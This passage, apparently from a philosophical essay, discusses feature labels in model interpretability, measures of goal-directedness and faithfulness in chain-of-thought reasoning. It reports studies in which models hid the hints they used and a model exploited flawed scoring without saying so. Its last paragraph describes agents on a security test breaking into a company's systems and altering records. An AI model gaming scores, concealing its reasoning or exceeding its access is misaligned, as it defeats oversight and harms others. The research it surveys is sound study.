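All of these accounts describe parts of a system by what they represent. The graph labels some features "Texas" instead of only numbering them, which is largely why the explanation of "Austin" is easy to follow. By the definition in the first section, such accounts aren't purely mechanical descriptions. The researchers may therefore seem to have used meaning to explain the model's behaviour rather than replaced meaning with mechanism.

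The opposite view is that the labels are only convenient names for causal roles. To test it, we can take them out.

| With the labels | Without them |
|---|---|
| The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features. | F1 activates F2. |
| The "Texas" and "capital" features activate the "say Austin" features. | F2 and F3 activate F4. |
| The "say Austin" features promote the word "Austin". | F4 promotes the marks "Austin". |
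| If we replace "Texas" with "California", the model prints "Sacramento". | If we replace F2 with F5, the model prints the marks "Sacramento". |

The right-hand column predicts the same results as the left, and nothing in the model responds to the labels that researchers write in their notes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation, which they proposed in 2025, also seems to favour this view. They require such an explanation to be about the model itself, to refer to things that really exist in it, to describe a causal process step by step and to be open to refutation. The right-hand column seems to meet these conditions as well as the left does. (Either column might fail the second if the features belong only to the replacement model, which is one reason to test them in the original.)

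The labels were useful guides, and researchers might not have found F1 to F5 without them. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by their apparent meanings before running the experiments, and the groups then behaved largely as predicted. But labels can help researchers find an explanation without being part of it.

A better objection comes from their experiments on opposites. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they examined in the parts of the graph common to the three languages, 20 were active in all three versions. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English sentence, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. (They had to add the new features at six times their normal strength, so the model was in a state that ordinary text would probably never produce.)

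The texts that activate one of these features have something in common that is hard to describe without referring to meaning. They don't share an alphabet. If we say F6 was active because the text was a request for an opposite, we explain the activation and can make predictions about new texts. We couldn't use a list of the texts to decide whether a new sentence in Portuguese belonged on it, and defining them as whatever activates F6 would make the explanation circular. As in Dennett's stockbroker example, someone could predict each case separately and still miss what the cases have in common.

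The labels also matter when we ask whether an answer is right. A model trained on texts that all named Houston as the capital of Texas might have the same arrangement of features but output "Houston" instead of "Austin". An unlabelled account would describe either model equally well. We can say that one answer is true and the other false only when we read "Texas" as the name of a state.

Whether we need the labels depends on what we want to explain. We can do without them to predict which marks the model will print after a particular interference, but we need them to know why the model is reliable across languages or whether its answer is correct. This doesn't make the meaning of "Texas" an extra force in the network, since the feature is a pattern of numbers, and changing it means changing those numbers. The meaning may still be physical, because it may depend on where the training text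 came from.

Researchers can also choose a poor label. A network called Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier researchers had looked for simple directions that represented black and white discs, without success. Nanda and colleagues looked instead for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the perspective of the player about to move, and could then read the state of every square almost perfectly. When they changed these states, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. "Mine" and "black" refer to the same discs on black's turn but to different discs on white's, so researchers can test which label fits.

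Such experiments won't always yield a single label for a feature. Lindsey and colleagues found that one of their "Texas" features responds mainly to texts about law and government in Texas. In the sentence about Dallas, it seems to function as a feature for the state itself, while elsewhere the law may matter more. The frog's signal posed the same problem, and the best description here may be no more precise than "something to do with Texas".

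### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think findings like these support calling some of what models do a kind of understanding. Following Wittgenstein, they take understanding to consist in seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels. A model has *conceptual* understanding when one feature connects many appearances of a thing, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects features in ways that match the facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, or when it tracks changing facts, as Othello-GPT does with the board. It has *principled* understanding when it replaces many memorised facts with a rule that generates them. Their main example of this is the network that learned addition modulo 113.

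This way of organising the evidence is useful, partly because a model could reach one level in some subject without reaching the next. But the highest level requires less than we usually expect of a person who understands a principle. The small network applies the rule for addition modulo 113 but can't state it. Claude 3.5 Haiku states the rule for carrying but doesn't apply it, at least to 36 + 59. The teacher can both state and apply the rule behind her argument about Moby.

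Beckmann and Queloz agree that the similarity to human understanding is limited. Models usually solve a problem by several methods at once, as with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and many of these methods work only in particular circumstances. Philosophers of science have often thought that deep understanding means explaining many things with a few principles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind, whereas a model can use that many. This explains why models don't need simple principles, but someone who thinks that understanding consists in grasping such principles could accept the explanation and still conclude that models often succeed without understanding.

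### Internal states and behaviour

In May 2026 Friedman and Duede objected that findings about a model's internal states need grounding in its behaviour. The microprocessor shows why this is reasonable. Some of its transistors responded strongly to the brightness of a pixel, but calling them brightness detectors on that basis alone would have misdescribed what they contribute to the chip's work. Likewise, if a feature is active whenever a text mentions Texas, that isn't enough to show that the model uses it to represent Texas.

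Interpretability researchers already partly accept this. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as their most important evidence, and Gurnee and colleagues define their method by its effects on what the model will say. But a single change in output is weak grounds for saying what a feature represents. If adding a feature makes the model print "Sacramento", the feature might represent California, or it might only promote that word. To tell which, we would have to see how adding it affects the model's answers to other questions, such as which ocean the state borders.

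We still need the internal evidence. Two systems could both answer 95 and both describe carrying the 1, although only one of them had carried it. Testing them on more sums might reveal a difference in their mistakes. But from their answers and explanations alone, we could easily conclude that both had used the school method, which would be wrong for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

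## How goals are identified from behaviour and stated reasons

We usually find out what people are trying to do by watching or asking them, without knowing anything about their brains. Suppose an experimenter puts cheese at the left end of a corridor, and a mouse standing in the middle runs left. It may have been after the cheese, or it may have a habit of turning left. As with the rat in the flooded maze, we can find out by changing the circumstances. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the right end and the mouse runs right, we have good grounds for thinking it is after the cheese, because that goal predicts its behaviour better than a habit of turning left does.

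### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how goal-directed a system is by comparing how well we can predict its actions if we assume it has a goal with how well we can predict them by guessing at random.

A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a *utility function*, U, gives each outcome a value, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A system might pursue U well or badly. So for each average level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. Let Q be the set of these policies. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

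MEG(π, U) = the maximum, over all q in Q, of E[log q(action | situation) − log(1/n)].

E is the average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural. The first term is higher when q gave a high probability to the actions the system took. The second subtracts what we would have got by treating all n actions as equally likely. (MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", and for a series of choices the terms are added up.)

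The mouse has two actions, so n is 2, and each q in Q amounts to a guess that it will run towards the cheese with some probability. If it really does so with probability p, the best guess is p itself, and the formula becomes

score = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) + log 2.

If p is 0.8, the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. As p approaches 1, the first two terms approach 0 and the score approaches log 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that moves at random has a p of 0.5 and scores 0. The score measures evidence. At a score of log 2, each run is twice as probable if the mouse is reliably after the cheese as if it moved at random, so ten such runs in a row are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable.

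| How the mouse moves | Score for reaching the cheese, if it is equally often at each end | Score if it is always at the left end |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The fourth row shows why the score depends on the situations we test. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time when the cheese's position varies, and scores 0. If the experimenter always puts the cheese on the left, the same mouse scores as high as one that follows the cheese.

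The score also depends on which goals we consider. If we had asked about the goal of being at the left end, the mouse that always turns left would have scored 0.69 in both columns. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it prints. They avoid the problem by letting us limit the goals to those about the effects of a system's actions. But we may then leave out the right effect. A mouse that is looking for warmth may score close to 0 if we measure only whether it gets cheese, so a low score is weak evidence that a system has no goals.

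A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. This makes sense because such reliable avoidance isn't accidental either, though MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of the score that would be negative for the mouse that runs away. A system can also score high without much of a mind. If a room is cold half the time, a thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating would score log 2 as well.

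### Ability and effort

A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time might not care much about cheese, or it might have a poor sense of smell. MEG doesn't distinguish these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do so by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

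In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging four measurements would halve this error. The researchers first tested separately how well each model could estimate heights. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated equally well during the full task. Suppose a random choice of blocks gives 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16 cm, and the simulated ones average 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then 0.5, even if a perfect builder would have reached 18 cm.

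Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the test measures something fairly stable about them.

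It is less clear that the method measures how much a model pursues goals in general. Everitt and colleagues point out that they tested only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what that training favoured. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, because these often made up the measurements instead of waiting for them. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the scores are probably out of date, but the method still applies.

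A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model's behaviour follows its goal when the surroundings change. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal across small grids with walls. Its performance didn't change significantly when they reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This counts against the rival explanation that the model had a habit of moving in one direction.

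They then added keys. When the model needed a key to open a door, it collected the key every time. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in about 67% of runs. It is hard to tell from this whether the model had a second goal of collecting keys, or only the original goal and a mistaken belief that keys help. A person who has played many video games might pick up the key because of such a belief. We could test this by telling the model clearly that the key does nothing and seeing whether it still goes out of its way to collect it.

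Arghal and colleagues conclude that we need to examine a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. A model that consistently fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal, and a model with a different goal may behave well for as long as that serves its goal. Their conclusion complements Friedman and Duede's demand that we check claims about internal states against behaviour.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

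A measure of goal-directedness doesn't settle whether a model wants anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, drawing on several theories of content and some of the Othello and addition experiments discussed earlier. But they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they consider it an open question whether models have these.

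Goldstein and Levinstein first consider *interpretationism*, the view, associated with Dennett and Davidson, that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour and that behaviour is complex enough. On this view, wanting something roughly means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A possible objection is that a model that only prints text does too little to qualify. They reply that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, and that some models now control robots.

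Better evidence comes from agents that write software. These are language models that can use tools such as file systems and web browsers. They divide a large job into parts, test their code and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that the error is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three reasons for caution:

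- The agent's goal comes from the user's instructions.
- Each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent doesn't build up lasting beliefs.
- Its behaviour reflects its original training, its later training and its instructions all at once, and these may not add up to a coherent set of desires.

The first reason seems weak, since an employee can still want to finish a task her manager gave her. The third is more serious, because we can't predict much from desires that conflict and have no settled order of priority.

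Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the biggest threat to the claim that a model has goals. A model may behave very differently when a question is slightly reworded, which makes it hard to see all its behaviour as serving one goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so the agent playing chess in one conversation can want to win without caring about the poem being written in another. The other is that a model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe to achieve it.

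The second reply needs an account of what pleases users that doesn't depend on what the model printed. If we assume that users wanted whatever it printed, the goal of pleasing them fits every possible answer and predicts none, like the mouse's "goal" of doing exactly what it does. The first reply is easier to test because we can vary the circumstances within a single conversation. A chess-playing agent should respond to different threats with different moves that all help it win. But if small changes in wording also changed its goal in the middle of a game, even that agent would hardly count as wanting to win.

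*Representationalism*, the rival view, holds that a belief or desire is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Instability is a problem here too, since a state that guides behaviour only under one wording may not play that part. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about settling whether models have beliefs and desires on this view, because researchers can examine everything inside a model, but they reach no verdict on current models.

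### Playing a character

Even stable behaviour might not reveal a model's own goals. An actor who plays a murderer threatens people convincingly every night without wanting to hurt anyone. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in "Role play with large language models" (2023) that we should think of a chatbot similarly. Its training text includes the words of many people and fictional characters, and it produces the kind of thing a particular character would say. On this view, the goals we infer from its words belong to the character.

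They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A model may say that it has thought of an object, but if we have it produce its final answer several times, it may name different objects that all fit its earlier replies. It was playing the part of someone who had made a choice, without having made one. (This needn't always be so. In the experiment in which researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" inside a model, it does seem to have settled on a sport before naming one.)

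Comparing a chatbot to an actor is useful partly because we know how to find out what an actor really wants. If the theatre catches fire, an actor playing a murderer stops threatening people and leaves. His own goals explain why he leaves and why he came to work, while the murderer's goals explain only what he does on stage. Similarly, if a chatbot easily drops an apparent goal when circumstances change, such as when it is told to play a different part, we have a reason to attribute the goal only to the character.

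An actor has a life outside the play, but a model may have nothing similar. Shanahan and his colleagues don't claim that it has hidden goals behind the character's. If no other goals explain its behaviour, the character's goals may be the only ones that help us predict what it will do, which would give an interpretationist a reason to call them real while the performance lasts. A representationalist could disagree if the model's internal states turned out to represent "what this character would want". In either case, a model that plays a thief and has access to a bank account can move real money, and Shanahan and his colleagues warn that role-playing agents could do serious harm.

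### Hints that models don't mention

We could also ask a model why it did something. Reasoning models write an explanation before they answer, called a *chain of thought*. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if its steps correspond to the process that actually produced the answer, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. The model that added 36 and 59 by one method but described another wasn't faithful in this sense, and researchers had to trace its internal steps to discover that.

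In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a simpler test. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably caused the change. They adjusted their figures for answers that change by chance. They then checked whether the model mentioned using the hint in its chain of thought. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

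In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with flawed scoring, which gave it points for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six versions of the task, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

The test with the professor works like the test with the mouse, except that we can also compare the result with what the model wrote. Some tests don't need a hint. If a model answers "yes" when we ask whether one river is longer than another, and also "yes" when we reverse the question, its arguments can't both be sound, and something other than the facts about the rivers probably influenced at least one answer.

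Newer findings are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but the comparison tested only one kind of hint, an appeal to someone's opinion. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how far a reader can rely on the reasoning to track what a model is doing. A model may seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out important influences. Many reasoning models also write a separate answer for the user after their chain of thought. According to *Lie to Me*, Xiong and colleagues found that the chain of thought may be the more faithful of the two, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how they diverge in models that anyone can download.

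Researchers at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative despite such omissions. A model can follow a simple hint such as "the professor thinks it's C" without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning when a hint takes several steps to use. We can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered steps probably weren't needed.

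### People who misreport their reasons

People also leave out influences on their choices. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

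Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment that is even closer to the tests on language models. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to hold both at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said this hint had helped them. One psychology professor said he had thought of monkeys swinging through trees.

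Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead infer plausible ones. In support, they found that people who only read about some of their experiments guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Lindsey and colleagues suggested something similar about the model that misdescribed its addition. The mistake may still arise differently in the two cases, and the similarity is only weak evidence that people and the model have similar minds.

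Some of the shoppers may also have been partly right. If they looked at the stockings from left to right, and the last pair tended to seem best, then a shopper who said "this one seemed better made" may have correctly reported one step in the process but missed its cause. Likewise, a model's explanation that leaves out the professor may be incomplete without being false. The model may have used the hint to choose which answer to find arguments for, and those arguments may then have led it to give that answer.

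These errors show that a sincere explanation doesn't prove what made someone act, though, as with the sum, it may still give good grounds for the answer. The errors don't show that people act without reasons. The shoppers presumably did want good stockings, since they would have rejected a torn pair wherever it lay. The position of the stockings was a cause of their choice but not a ground for it. A professor's opinion, by contrast, may be quite a good ground for choosing C, so a model that follows it without saying so has left out a reason.

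The experiments even slightly support the view that reasons are causes. We can call a person's report of her reason mistaken only if something else made the difference to her choice. Davidson thought that making this difference distinguished the reason a person acted on from the other reasons she had. Experimenters who know what they changed can sometimes identify what made the difference better than the person who chose.

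### Purposes in a record of events

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of computer-security skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. This purpose would not appear in a list of their actions, but it connects many of them and suggests what the agents would have done differently if they had already understood the scoring. The explanation is uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records, some activity was missing from those records, and the agents under investigation had altered a few of them.
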